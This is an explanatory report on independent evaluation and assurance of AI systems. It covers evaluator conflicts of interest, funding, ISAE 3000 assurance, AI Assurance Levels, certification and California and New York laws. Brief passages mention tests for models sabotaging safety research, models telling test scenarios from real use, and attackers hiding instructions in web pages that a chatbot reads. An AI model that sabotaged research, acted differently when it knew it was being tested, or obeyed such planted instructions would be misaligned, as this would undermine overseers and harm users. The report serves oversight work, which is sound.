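A developer can also pay for the test questions. FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI introduced in November 2024. OpenAI had commissioned the original 300 problems and owned them. Epoch AI did not disclose this until 20 December, the day OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25%, far above any earlier model's score.

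Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know about OpenAI's role. Epoch AI apologised in January 2025, saying that its contract had prevented it from naming OpenAI until around the launch of o3 and that it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. OpenAI had access to the problems and to most of the solutions. As protection, OpenAI agreed verbally not to train on them, and Epoch AI kept the solutions to a set of about 50 problems to itself.

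When Epoch AI tested the released version of o3 in April 2025, the model scored about 10%. The released model was not the one OpenAI had tested in December, and the two tests differed in computing budget and selection of problems, so the lower score does not show that OpenAI trained on the answers. But after the secrecy about funding, many people were ready to believe that it had. If Epoch AI had named its client in November, readers could have asked about access to the answers before OpenAI's score came out.

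Epoch AI is a non-profit that relies mainly on donors, and it publishes donations of $70,000 or more. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists $22.7 million from the grantmaker Coefficient Giving in October 2026 and a $70,000 grant for FrontierMath in March 2025. Large donations make an evaluator less dependent on developers, but they can also make it dependent on one donor.

### Scale AI and Goodfire: who owns the evaluator

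Scale AI sells training data to AI developers and also runs a laboratory that tests models. In early 2025 it announced a partnership with the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed CAISI. According to Scale AI, the two would develop tests together, developers could have their models tested at Scale, and each developer could decide whether to share the results with the government. Scale presented this as a way for the government to get independent testing without building its own facilities.

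In June 2025, Meta paid about $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale, without voting rights. Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to lead Meta's work on advanced AI. Summer Yue, the research director quoted in Scale's announcement about the institute, also moved to Meta. A rival developer that used Scale would now be sending an unreleased model to a company almost half owned by Meta. Nobody has shown that Scale favoured Meta in a test, but the government had chosen an evaluator whose ownership could change at any time. A contract can require the evaluator to report a change of ownership and can let either side withdraw if one occurs.

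Goodfire's conflict involves a proposed acquisition by OpenAI that did not go ahead. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported that Altman and other OpenAI leaders spoke several times with Goodfire after the security breaches of summer 2026. Anthropic already backed Goodfire. According to Mowshowitz, Goodfire reportedly turned OpenAI down because it thought it could do more good in another way. It then became one of the four organisations assessing OpenAI from within.

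Refusing more than $5 billion is some evidence that Goodfire values its independence. But its owners may expect another offer, which would give them reason to stay on good terms with the likely buyer. Anthropic's backing creates an opposing interest, because a competitor could gain from an unflattering report about OpenAI. The two interests do not cancel out, since they may affect different decisions. The risk to the public is smaller than it would be if Goodfire were judging whether OpenAI's models are safe.

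### Staff, donors and effective altruism

People often move between developers and evaluators. The Information reported in *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* that Altman was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher now at Goodfire. Barnes worked at OpenAI before starting the team that became METR, and Miles Brundage, the lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, left OpenAI in 2024. Former employees know where a developer's problems are likely to be. They may also have friends there, hold its shares or want to return. Koivula and Tlaie note that people who leave AI companies usually cannot sell their shares for some time, so an evaluator that hires them may take on a financial conflict of interest that neither side can end quickly.

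Donors also connect METR to Anthropic. METR's funders include the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose money comes mostly from Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic. METR began as a team at the Alignment Research Center, which received about $1.5 million in 2022 in grants recommended by Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Holden Karnofsky, who then helped lead Open Philanthropy, is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. METR does not now list Coefficient Giving as a donor, but its list is incomplete.

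Many of these people and funds belong to or are close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money and careers can do the most good. It has put a lot of both into preventing AI catastrophes. Critics argue that evaluators from this background share assumptions that outsiders do not. An evaluator whose donors fear a catastrophe may be quick to see signs of one and may neglect ordinary harms such as discrimination. Critics also suspect that such an evaluator will be too lenient with Anthropic, whose founders have personal ties to the movement. These would be different errors, so a harsh report on one developer is not enough to dispel both suspicions.

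Evaluators can answer the part of this criticism about money with their published policies. METR says that accurate and impartial assessments are its highest priority, and that it tries to reduce conflicts of interest and discloses any that remain. Its donors also include foundations with no particular connection to effective altruism, such as Pew and Packard. Transluce points to its rule against editorial control by funders. The policies cover shared beliefs less fully, and these are harder to disclose than a donation. Evaluators can also reply that people worried about catastrophes built much of this field before companies or governments would pay for it, and that excluding them would leave very few experts. That is true, but it is a reason to add people from other backgrounds. If a consultancy, a government institute and METR all studied the same claim and agreed, a shared outlook would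 be a less likely explanation.

### Can evaluators grow without payment?

Apollo Research says it became a company because a non-profit would struggle to meet demand, and the staffing figures make this plausible. Its pilot at OpenAI amounts to two years of work for one person. Repeating it twice a year at five developers would take 20 full-time staff. METR, one of the largest evaluators, lists about 27 technical staff, who also do research, investigate incidents and test new models.

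Salaries are a large part of the problem. Barnes wrote that fundraising limits METR's recruiting, especially because pay at AI companies has risen steeply. Computing is also expensive. METR used its $400,000 in credits on a single incident, with only three people working on OpenAI's premises. An evaluator that paid for its own computing would need to raise that much for each similar incident.

Philanthropy can still support organisations of a useful size. Epoch AI lists more than $34 million in grants from Coefficient Giving between March 2025 and October 2026. A few evaluators funded this way could probably assess the handful of companies that build frontier models, if they did not have to do it continuously. But a grant can end when a donor loses interest, and as AI companies grow, more of the people rich enough to give will have made their money from AI.

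Donations are much less suited to testing what deployers build. Thousands of banks, hospitals and shops have chatbots, and few donors want to pay for someone to check what a chatbot says about overdraft fees. At an assumed $200 an hour, PwC's 520 hours on Standard Chartered's email tool would cost $104,000. Deployers benefit directly from this work and can afford it, so most of them will go on paying their evaluators. The objection is therefore largely right about ordinary applications, but for frontier models it is a reason to find money that does not come from the company under test.

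### What the remedies would fix

The main proposals deal with different parts of the problem, and several would work better together.

| Remedy | What it would improve | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Readers can discount a report from an evaluator with an interest in the result | It is cheap, but the interest remains |
| Cooling-off periods | Evaluators have less reason to please a possible future employer | Fewer experts are available in a field that has too few |
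| Pooled fund | No single client can reward or punish an evaluator | The industry still supplies the money |
| Assignment by a third party | Companies cannot shop for a lenient evaluator | The evaluator may lack the right skills, and a company may refuse to take part |
| Public funding | Evaluators do not need the industry's money | Budgets are slow, and politicians can apply pressure |
| Payment by buyers or insurers | The people who would bear the losses choose the evaluator | They may lack access, and each may wait for someone else to pay |

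Disclosure is the obvious first step, and Brundage and colleagues would make it mandatory for financial relationships. It would have prevented most of the trouble over FrontierMath, but it works less well when readers cannot judge how much a relationship mattered. METR says in a footnote that its relationship with OpenAI influenced some decisions, but does not say which sentences would otherwise have been different.

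Brundage and colleagues argue that cooling-off periods should apply both to people who leave a company for an evaluator and to those who leave an evaluator for a company. Someone has to pay people during these periods, or they will avoid the field. Koivula and Tlaie also want evaluators to rotate after a set period with one company, as auditors of listed companies in the United Kingdom must. Each rotation means losing an evaluator who knows the developer's systems.

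Koivula and Tlaie mainly propose a pooled fund, to which each leading developer would contribute about 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. When they wrote in July 2025, this was $10 million to $50 million for a top company, roughly what a large American company pays its financial auditors. $10 million would cover the credits for 25 investigations like METR's, at $400,000 each. The fund would choose and pay the evaluators. An independent non-profit would run it, with advice from industry and civil society, and the Frontier Model Forum could supply the first money.

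This comes close to the central payment in Gujarat, and it would take both the choice of evaluator and the fee out of the developer's control. Developers would still control access, so a developer could give more access to evaluators it liked and respond slowly to the others. Developers might also collectively prefer a small budget or lenient evaluators. The fund would therefore need rules that prevent the forum's members from appointing the fund's managers or cutting its income after a bad report.

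A third party does not have to assign evaluators at random. A public body or the fund could keep a list of qualified evaluators for each subject and draw from those who fit the job. If only two organisations can do a particular kind of work, a draw between them gives very little protection, and having the other one re-check the work would probably be more useful.

Public money already supports some of this work. The UK's AI Security Institute is among METR's funders, and METR earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. Governments can pay for tests that no company would order. But they also want their own AI industries to succeed, so a government institute may hesitate to embarrass a leading domestic company. The Scale AI case shows that a government that hands its testing to a private firm also takes on that firm's conflicts of interest.

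Insurers have the most natural reason to want strict tests, because they lose money when things go wrong. Koivula and Tlaie recall that after a boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. It grew into the first TÜV, one of the German organisations that now inspect cars, machines and medical devices. An insurer could offer an AI developer a lower premium in return for a credible assessment. However, boilers failed one at a time and often enough for insurers to learn the risks. An AI failure could affect many customers at once, and insurers have no record of the worst cases to help them set a price. Koivula and Tlaie therefore think that insurance will need the support of clear liability laws.

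Buyers can pay too, as the bank does when it tests its own chatbot. To test the underlying model, hundreds of banks could share the cost of one evaluator, which would answer to them and not to the developer. They would have to persuade the developer to give access, and a bank that did not contribute might benefit just as much. Governments are large enough buyers to avoid some of this difficulty, and Brundage and colleagues want them to require audits of the frontier AI they buy, especially for health and defence.

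The bank can use parts of the Gujarat design in its own pilot without waiting for any of these institutions. Its audit committee, rather than the team that built the chatbot, could choose the evaluator from a shortlist. The bank should fix the fee in advance and pay it whatever the result. A second firm could then rescore 60 of the 300 conversations without seeing the first firm's scores, and the bank should tell the first firm about this check from the start. The check would add some cost, and the second firm would need the full transcripts, so the bank's contract with the first firm has to allow the bank to share them.

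## What separates a pilot from full assurance

Suppose the bank chose its evaluator carefully, fixed the fee in advance and had a second firm rescore part of the work. It would have a good pilot but not assurance, because no firm would have signed a conclusion about a stated claim. Accountants already have detailed rules for assurance work, and evaluators can apply most of them to AI systems.

### The parts of an assurance engagement

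The main rules are in *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) standard for assurance on anything other than past financial results. According to the IAASB's *ISSA 5000 Sustainability Assurance Fact Sheet* (2025), it still applies to all such subjects except sustainability, which now has its own standard. Firms outside accountancy may also use ISAE 3000 if they follow ethics and quality control rules at least as demanding as the profession's.

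Under ISAE 3000, the practitioner (the person or firm giving the assurance) separates the thing under examination from what somebody has claimed about it. A bank might claim that in March its chatbot stated the correct overdraft fee in at least 99% of conversations where a customer asked for it. The practitioner must decide whether that claim is materially wrong, meaning wrong enough to matter to the people relying on it.

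An assurance engagement has four roles besides the practitioner's. The bank is the responsible party because it runs the chatbot. The measurer is whoever scored the March conversations, perhaps the bank's analysts or an outside evaluator. The engaging party hires the practitioner and could be the bank's audit committee. The intended users are those who will rely on the conclusion, such as an insurer. One organisation can hold several of these roles, and the practitioner may also do the measuring, but the bank cannot give assurance on its own claim.

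The criteria have to be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable, and the intended users must be able to see them. For the fee claim, they would include the fee table that applied in March, a definition of what counts as a question about a fee, and a rule for scoring partly correct answers. A rule that counted every refusal as correct would not be neutral, because the bank could then reach 99% with a chatbot that refused every question.

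The practitioner then needs enough good evidence, and must consider evidence that contradicts the claim as well as evidence that supports it. The bank must state in writing that it has handed over all the relevant information it knows of. The practitioner compares this statement with the other evidence, keeps records that an experienced outsider could follow, and signs and dates a written report. If the evidence does not support approving the claim outright, the practitioner can approve it except for a particular problem, reject it, or decline to reach a conclusion.

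Clients have limited power to steer this process. If the bank restricted the work so much that the practitioner expected to be unable to reach a conclusion, the practitioner could not accept the job as assurance unless a law required it. The bank also could not change the terms after a bad first week without a reasonable justification, and even then the practitioner could not ignore the evidence already collected. In a pilot, by contrast, changing the plan is often sensible, as it was at Changi Airport.

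Much of what AI evaluators sell falls outside these rules. Most pilots resemble either consulting or an agreed-upon procedures engagement, and neither is assurance. In an agreed-upon procedures engagement, the client and the firm agree on which tests to run, and the firm reports the results without an overall conclusion.

### Limited and reasonable assurance

In a reasonable assurance engagement, the practitioner reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and gives a positive opinion. The report on the bank might read, "In our opinion, the bank's statement about March is correct in all material respects." In a limited assurance engagement, the practitioner does less work and accepts a higher risk. The conclusion would be closer to "On the work we did, nothing came to our attention that makes us believe the statement is materially wrong."

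Someone who had looked at almost nothing could truthfully write the second sentence. The IAASB therefore requires enough work to raise readers' confidence by a clearly meaningful amount. The practitioner must also summarise the work and warn readers that the assurance is substantially lower than a reasonable assurance engagement would give. A practitioner who finds a sign of a material error must keep investigating until they can say whether the claim is wrong. Neither level corresponds to a percentage, so "reasonable assurance" does not mean 95% confidence.

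The levels also differ in how closely the practitioner examines the client's controls, the checks meant to prevent or catch errors. For limited assurance, the practitioner only has to consider the process that produced the client's figures. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner has to evaluate the design of the relevant controls and confirm that they exist, which takes more than asking staff. If the conclusion depends on those controls, or if other tests cannot provide enough evidence alone, the practitioner also has to test whether the controls work.

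AI systems often meet that last condition. Suppose the bank claims that its chatbot cannot show a customer someone else's balance. No sample of conversations could establish this. But if the account system releases data only for the customer who has logged in, the chatbot has no other balance to reveal, whatever a fraudster types. A practitioner can read the account system's code, find out who can change it, and attack the connection directly. Balances may also leak by other routes, such as memory shared between conversations, so these need checking too. The bank could still learn more about this risk from a few days spent examining the control than from thousands of conversations without a leak.

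### Where the criteria run out

*We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* (Brown, 2026) describes how ISAE 3000 has already been tried on algorithms. The EU's Digital Services Act requires independent audits of very large online platforms, and the European Commission modelled the audit method on ISAE 3000 and required reasonable assurance. The auditors could handle questions about procedure, such as whether a platform had followed its own policies. They had far more trouble judging how the algorithms behaved, because there were almost no criteria for doing so and each audit firm had to develop its own from the text of the law.

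Brown's company, BABL AI, sells AI audits and lobbied for the Commission's approach, so Brown has an interest in calling it a success. Brown's admission that auditors were technically unprepared is easier to believe because it runs against that interest. Brown also accepts that some assurance concepts need reworking for systems whose answers vary. Nobody has settled how many outputs are sufficient evidence, or what counts as a material error when outputs vary randomly.

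The bank's claim about fees avoids most of this problem because the practitioner can check the chatbot's answers against the fee table. There is no similar reference for a claim that the chatbot is "fair" or "safe", so the practitioner and the bank would have to write the criteria themselves, then persuade the insurer that they had not chosen criteria that were easy to meet.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

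For frontier developers, Brundage and colleagues propose a separate scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). ISAE 3000's two levels describe how much confidence a practitioner has in a particular claim. Higher AALs also cover more, from one system over a few weeks to everything a company does. A high level does not imply a good result, since an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

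| Level | Time | Access | Evidence | Readiness, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, its reasoning, safeguards that the auditor can switch off, and a little internal information | The auditor's own tests, some red-teaming, interviews with key staff, and the company's formal statements | Possible now |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some model internals, samples of training logs, computing records, safety cases and incident reports | Repeats of some company tests, extensive red-teaming, decision records, interviews across departments, and checks that the audited model is the one in use | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
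| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, training data and safety-related communications, with authority to examine anything | Continuous monitoring of models and computing, and review of major decisions as they happen | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records of the whole infrastructure, plus physical sites and staff at short notice | Hardware checks, several separate audit teams, unannounced inspections, and rewards for whistleblowers | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

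In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues described AAL-1 as the peak of current practice. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Their rough cost estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the two highest levels.

An AAL-1 auditor can find dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, and obvious gaps between a company's policies and its documents. The auditor takes most of what the company says on trust, so concealment would probably succeed. At AAL-2, auditors can catch negligence and cherry-picked results, but they still assume the company is not actively deceiving them. AAL-3 should expose most concealment. AAL-4 is for cases where even a determined, well-funded cheat must not succeed, such as an agreement on AI safety between the United States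 and China.

The levels become broader because an auditor who is right about one system can still be wrong about the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error. A developer's public product may be well controlled while an internal model has wider permissions and weaker safeguards. The bank could make the same mistake by testing only its website chatbot when its call-centre staff use the same model with access to every account.

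Some work since January has gone beyond AAL-1 in some respects. Apollo Research's pilot at OpenAI resembles AAL-2 in length and access to training data and monitoring systems, but its scope is too narrow to support AAL-2's broader conclusions.

The name "limited assurance" for AAL-1 is also a little misleading. Brundage and colleagues concede that AAL-1 work would not qualify as an audit under some standards in other fields, and that frontier AI has no accepted and sufficiently detailed set of audit criteria. ISAE 3000 requires suitable criteria even for limited assurance. An AAL-1 report may therefore be useful without meeting the accountants' definition of limited assurance.

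### The bank's chatbot under both

The AALs would be excessive for the bank because it has not trained a frontier model. Its realistic alternative to a pilot is a reasonable assurance engagement on one or two claims, such as the claim about fees in March.

| | Pilot | Reasonable assurance on the fee claim |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | One use of the chatbot and a few ranked risks | Anything that could make the claim materially wrong |
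| Criteria | Scoring rules that the bank and the evaluator develop together | Suitable criteria that the insurer can also read |
| Sample | 300 conversations, mostly invented | A random sample of real conversations from March |
| Access | A test copy with dummy accounts | The live configuration, logs, change records and staff |
| Controls | Usually outside the scope | How the bank updates the fee table, who checks it, and whether the check works |
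| Duration | Two to four weeks | Probably months, including the month that the claim covers |
| Follow-up | A retest, if time and money remain | Events up to the date of the report, and a response to important facts that emerge later |
| Liability | Often a notice denying it | A firm signs the conclusion and takes responsibility for it |

Full assurance requires a sample that can support the claim. If all 300 conversations in a pilot were about fees and every answer was right, the 95% upper bound on the error rate would be about 1%, just enough to support the bank's claim of 99% accuracy. A single wrong answer would raise the bound to about 1.6%. With 1,000 conversations, the practitioner could find four wrong answers and the bound would still be below 1%. Using real conversations is a bigger improvement than the larger sample, because the result does not depend on how well an evaluator imagined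 the bank's customers.

The review of controls can also catch a wrong fee in the bank's table, which a pilot would miss because the evaluator scores answers against that table. A practitioner who asks how fees get into the table and compares some of them with the bank's published prices has a good chance of noticing the error.

Liability is less clear-cut than it appears in the table. A practitioner who relies on an outside AI specialist remains fully responsible for the conclusion, and so has a strong reason to check the specialist's work. But whether a customer or an insurer could recover money from the practitioner after a faulty conclusion would depend on the contract and national law.

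### Whether anyone can certify an AI system

The best-known doubt about certifying frontier models as safe is that the science is still too young, which the AI Security Institute (AISI) raised in 2024 in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. AISI does not appear to have revised that view. In February 2026, it wrote that the field had not settled on best practice for evaluating whole AI systems as opposed to models. In April, it reported that Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 had made no spontaneous attempt to sabotage safety research in its tests. It warned that this was not enough to conclude that they never would, partly because every model it tested could reliably tell the test scenarios from real use when asked. In July, it announced the international network's guidance for evaluators, which should make results easier to compare but does not make them certificates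 of safety.

The rest of the British government has also avoided certifying AI products. Its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) leaves product certification out of its scope. The roadmap considers certifying the methods that assurance firms use, such as a procedure for bias audits, but judges the market too immature. One objection is that certificates are static while good practice is still changing, so a certificate could suggest a consensus that does not exist. Another is that certification could take too long. Approval under an international scheme for certifying cybersecurity products took six months to a year on average, and many AI systems would have changed by then.

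Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic submitted models to the institute but objected that its methods differ from those of its American counterpart. If two official testers can reach different results because they measure differently, neither result is a good basis for a certificate.

A more fundamental objection is that tests cannot establish the most a model can do. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that the current approach to evaluation cannot overcome this limitation. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, offer a partial answer: a statistical test of whether a model's success rate is below a set threshold. The test can support a claim about the tasks and conditions tested, but not about what a more skilled attacker would achieve. Bukkapatnam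 and Karuturi say that current evaluations rarely provide even this much evidence.

The case for certification is much stronger when its subject is narrower. *AI assessments*, by the accountancy body ACCA and the accounting firm EY, distinguishes assessments of governance, of conformity with rules, and of performance. Firms already certify organisations' governance against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. UKAS, Britain's national accreditation body, is developing accreditation for this kind of certification.

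Such a certificate provides little evidence of how an AI system behaves. If the bank held one, customers could infer that it had assigned responsibility for the chatbot, assessed the risks and set up a process for handling them. The chatbot could still quote the wrong fee to everyone who asked. As Brown points out, an organisation with excellent AI governance documents can still deploy a biased hiring model. The certificate is indirect evidence because a bank with a working complaints process will probably discover the wrong fee sooner, but it can't replace testing the chatbot's answers.

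A body could also certify a narrow property of a fixed system. Given an agreed standard, it could confirm that a particular version of the chatbot states the right overdraft fee in at least 99% of a defined set of conversations. This would not contradict the institute's 2024 view, which was about declaring a system safe. Other industries also certify products that are not safe in every circumstance, such as cars, but engineers have decades of accident records showing which car tests predict injuries. Nobody has comparable evidence linking AI test scores to harm in use, so for now the tests could not support certifying an AI system as "safe".

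### How a pilot becomes a sales claim

Companies have growing reasons to present a pilot as stronger assurance than it is. In June 2026, techUK reported in *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* that investors were asking for assurance evidence before investing, insurers were considering assurance when deciding on cover, and procurement teams were starting to write AI governance into contracts.

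Suppose the company that built the bank's chatbot wants to sell it to other banks. The evaluator reported finding no disclosed balances in 300 test conversations. In its case study, the bank shortens this to "independent testing found no data leaks". The seller then calls the product "independently assured" in its brochure. When a second bank asks on its procurement form whether the product has third-party assurance, the seller ticks "yes", and the second bank's directors hear that the chatbot is certified. At each step, someone has dropped a condition or used a slightly stronger word, perhaps without meaning to mislead. ACCA and EY found that policy documents sometimes use "audit", "assurance" and "certification" interchangeably, so the person who wrote the form may not have known the difference.

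*When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim*, an essay on how OpenAI reported on persuasion in its GPT-4o system card, accepts that no public document can include the full internal record. Its test is whether a reader can still follow the reasoning from the task to the result, then to the threshold and the safeguards, and finally to the judgement about the remaining risk. A reader of the brochure could not follow that reasoning past the first step.

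The bank's pilot would support this statement:

> In October 2026, a firm that the bank chose and paid held 300 written conversations in English with version 4.2 of the chatbot, using a test copy with invented accounts. The chatbot did not reveal another customer's balance in any of them. The firm did not test other languages or examine the bank's controls.

It would not support this one:

> Independent experts have certified that our chatbot is safe and protects customers' data.

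| Words in the second statement | What is wrong with them |
|---|---|
| "Independent experts" | The firm was a third party, but readers no longer learn that the bank chose and paid it |
| "have certified" | No authorised body compared the chatbot with a standard |
| "our chatbot" | The firm tested one version in a test copy, and customers may be using another |
| "is safe" | The finding concerns one kind of failure |
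| "protects customers' data" | Balances are only one kind of data, nobody examined the controls, and 300 clean conversations cannot rule out a failure rate just under 1% |

If the AI Security Institute has tested a product's underlying model, the seller may also cite that testing to make the product seem more credible. Raconteur's *What the UK's AI Security Institute means for buyers not builders* explains that the institute does not assess what a model will do in a particular organisation, and that the deployer is still responsible for how its AI service behaves. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes the institute's findings as the results of controlled tests, not an assessment of present real-world risks.

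A claim of assurance under ISAE 3000 is easier to check. Practitioners may say they followed the standard only if they met all its relevant requirements, and their signed report must identify the criteria and the level of assurance. A buyer who sees the standard's name in a brochure can ask for that report.

### When a result expires

The bank should stop relying on a pilot's findings about what the chatbot writes as soon as it adopts a new version of the model, even if the developer calls the update minor. It can keep some findings that don't depend on the model, such as a finding that the account system releases data only to the customer who has logged in.

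If a bank gives its chatbot a new tool after the pilot, the chatbot might need another test. If the chatbot can make payments, a mistake that once produced a wrong sentence could move money. If it can search the web, an attacker can hide instructions on a page it reads. The AI Security Institute lists new tools among the changes that call for another test, along with further training for a particular field and an increase in the amount of text a model can consider at once.

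New users ask different questions, even if the system stays the same. If the bank opens the chatbot to business customers, or to people who write in Polish, the old failure rate is not a reliable estimate for them, though it may still hold for the original customers.

Smaller changes are harder to notice. Brundage and colleagues mention a looser filter, a different source of information, or software that sends some requests to another model at certain times of day. A bank employee could rewrite the chatbot's instructions in an afternoon and not think of the chatbot as a new system. A test result can also become outdated when the bank has changed nothing, because outsiders may discover a new way around the model's safeguards.

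An ordinary assurance report does not solve this problem. Under ISAE 3000, practitioners consider events up to the date of the report and must respond to facts they learn later that might have changed the report, but they have no duty to run more tests after the report date.

For continuous assurance, Brundage and colleagues propose checking things more often the faster they change. Auditors would review a company's governance once or twice a year, examine releases and serious incidents as they occurred, and monitor the system's behaviour automatically. Each certificate would list the conditions it depended on, such as the model version and safety settings. If one of these changed materially, the auditor would flag or downgrade the certificate until a review was complete. The main gap in this plan is the lack of agreement on how large a change must be to count as material.

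The bank could build a modest version. Its contract would have to require the developer to give notice of changes to the model, and its own staff would have to log every change to the instructions, filters and fee tables. After each change, the evaluator would run a standard set of questions and some new ones. The bank could limit the work by testing in tiers, as the AI Security Institute does. Automated tests take a few days, and a worrying result leads to one or two weeks of manual work and, if necessary, several weeks of work by experts. The institute does not yet know how often the quick tests miss something the slower ones would find, so the bank should occasionally run the slower ones even after a clean result.

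People would also have to read a random sample of real conversations. If they read 100 a week and a change raised the failure rate from 1% to 5%, they would soon notice, because they would find about five failures a week instead of one. A rise from 1% to 1.5% could go unnoticed for many months. Someone outside the chatbot team also needs the authority to withdraw the bank's public claim while the evaluator investigates. Otherwise the bank could go on advertising the October result on its website after its staff had found that the result no longer held.

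## Laws and accreditation for AI evaluators

So far, the conditions on evaluators have come from contracts, professional standards and the evaluators' own policies. Governments have begun to add laws, but most are too new for anyone to judge how well they work. The exception is New York City's law on outside audits of AI hiring tools, which the city has enforced since 2023. Researchers and state auditors have both examined how employers responded to it.

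### New York City's law on hiring tools

New York City passed Local Law 144, which covers AI hiring tools, in 2021. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *DCWP AEDT FAQ*, the law took effect on 1 January 2023, and enforcement began that July. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) lists an employer's three main duties: to hire an independent auditor for a bias audit every year, to post a summary of the results on its website, and to tell candidates about the tool. The law has no pass mark. An employer can keep using a tool with an impact ratio of 0.5 for women as long as it publishes the figure, though ordinary discrimination law still applies.

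*Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found only 18 with a posted audit report (4.6%) and 13 with a posted notice (3.3%). The others had not necessarily broken the law. Some may not have used such a tool, and others may have decided that the law did not cover theirs. Outsiders cannot tell these employers from ones that ignored the law, because none of them post anything. The paper calls this "null compliance".

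Employers have a lot of room to decide that they are exempt. Fisher Phillips' *New York lawmakers aim to close loopholes* explains that the law applies only when a tool plays the predominant role in a decision. Under the city's rules, this includes a tool whose score carries more weight than any other criterion. If a bank hiring tellers gives a tool's score 40% of the weight and an interview 60%, it could conclude that it needs no audit. If it split the 60% equally between an interview and a written test, the tool would carry the most weight and the bank would need an audit, although the score could affect applicants just as much in both cases. State lawmakers have proposed closing this loophole and letting applicants sue employers, developers and vendors.

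The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144 in December 2025. DLA Piper reports that the review called enforcement "ineffective". Among 32 companies, the city had found one problem and the state's auditors found at least 17, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*. Applicants often don't know that an AI tool is screening them, according to the comptroller's newsletter (copy posted by 100 Percent Bronx, 2025), which helps explain why the city had received only two complaints in two years. The city also had trouble spotting violations when employers disclosed nothing. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the city promised to adopt most of the recommendations. DCI performs the audits that the law requires, so it would gain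 from stricter enforcement.

More skilled and independent auditors would not have solved these problems, because they have no effect on an employer that never hires one. A law on evaluators also has to specify who must be audited and give someone a way to find companies that did not get a required audit.

### California's SB 813

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026, as Fox-Sowell (2026) reported in *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*. The first, SB 813, creates a category of auditor called an independent verification organisation (IVO). Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency selects the IVOs. By 1 January 2028, the agency must write the application requirements, designation criteria, and procedures for suspending or removing IVOs. It must also consult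 working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies and experts in AI safety.

An IVO is an AI auditor that the agency recognises as having shown expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems and choosing how to measure them. The law defines a "covered AI audit" more narrowly than this suggests, as an examination of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. For example, an auditor might check whether staff at a frontier developer follow the safety framework that SB 53, an earlier California law, requires large developers to publish.

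The final text of SB 813 applies to AI systems and models in general, although Stan described it as a law about testing frontier models. SB 813 does not require any company to hire an IVO or undergo an audit. It also gives IVOs no right to see a developer's models or records, so an IVO's access will still depend on its contract with the company.

When assessing an applicant's independence, the agency must consider at least whether the applicant manages its conflicts of interest and stays free of the assessed company's control. An IVO may take payment from that company at market rates, but the payment cannot depend on the result. The developer can still choose and pay its own auditor, as the factories in Gujarat did. Each IVO must also report to the agency and the legislature every year on its methods and on any changes in funding that affect its independence. It may redact the report but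 must explain the redactions as far as security and secrecy allow.

The successive drafts in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that legislators weakened the legal protection developers would get from an audit. The March 2025 version would have given developers civil immunity for harms caused by a certified model, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). Private bodies chosen by the state's attorney general would have issued the certificates. A later draft offered only a rebuttable presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which an injured person could try to disprove. The final law has neither protection, and if someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action".

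Immunity would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification, but also to look for the most lenient certifier. People harmed by a certified model would have borne the losses from the certifier's mistakes. The final version avoids that danger but gives developers much less reason to take part. An audit could even hurt a company in court, for example if it found a fault that the company then did not fix.

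### California's register of auditors

The second law, AB 1405, regulates the people who perform covered audits. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the Government Operations Agency must open a public register by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a covered AI audit in California without registering.

Registration mostly requires disclosure. An auditor states its name, its accreditations, the laws it audits against, the standards it applies and the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate. It does not have to pass an examination, and the agency must publish a statement that registration is not an endorsement. The law also requires a registered auditor to put its registration number on its advertisements, so a buyer who has not read that statement may still think the auditor is officially approved.

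The rules on independence are more detailed than SB 813's:

| Situation | Rule under AB 1405 |
|---|---|
| The auditor has a financial, business, employment or other tie to the company | It may not do the audit if the tie would reasonably be expected to impair its independence; reasonable pay for the audit is not such a tie by itself |
| The auditor designed, built or ran what it would be auditing | It may not audit its own work |
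| The company offers a job to someone on the audit | That person may not seek, negotiate or accept a job there while taking part in the audit |
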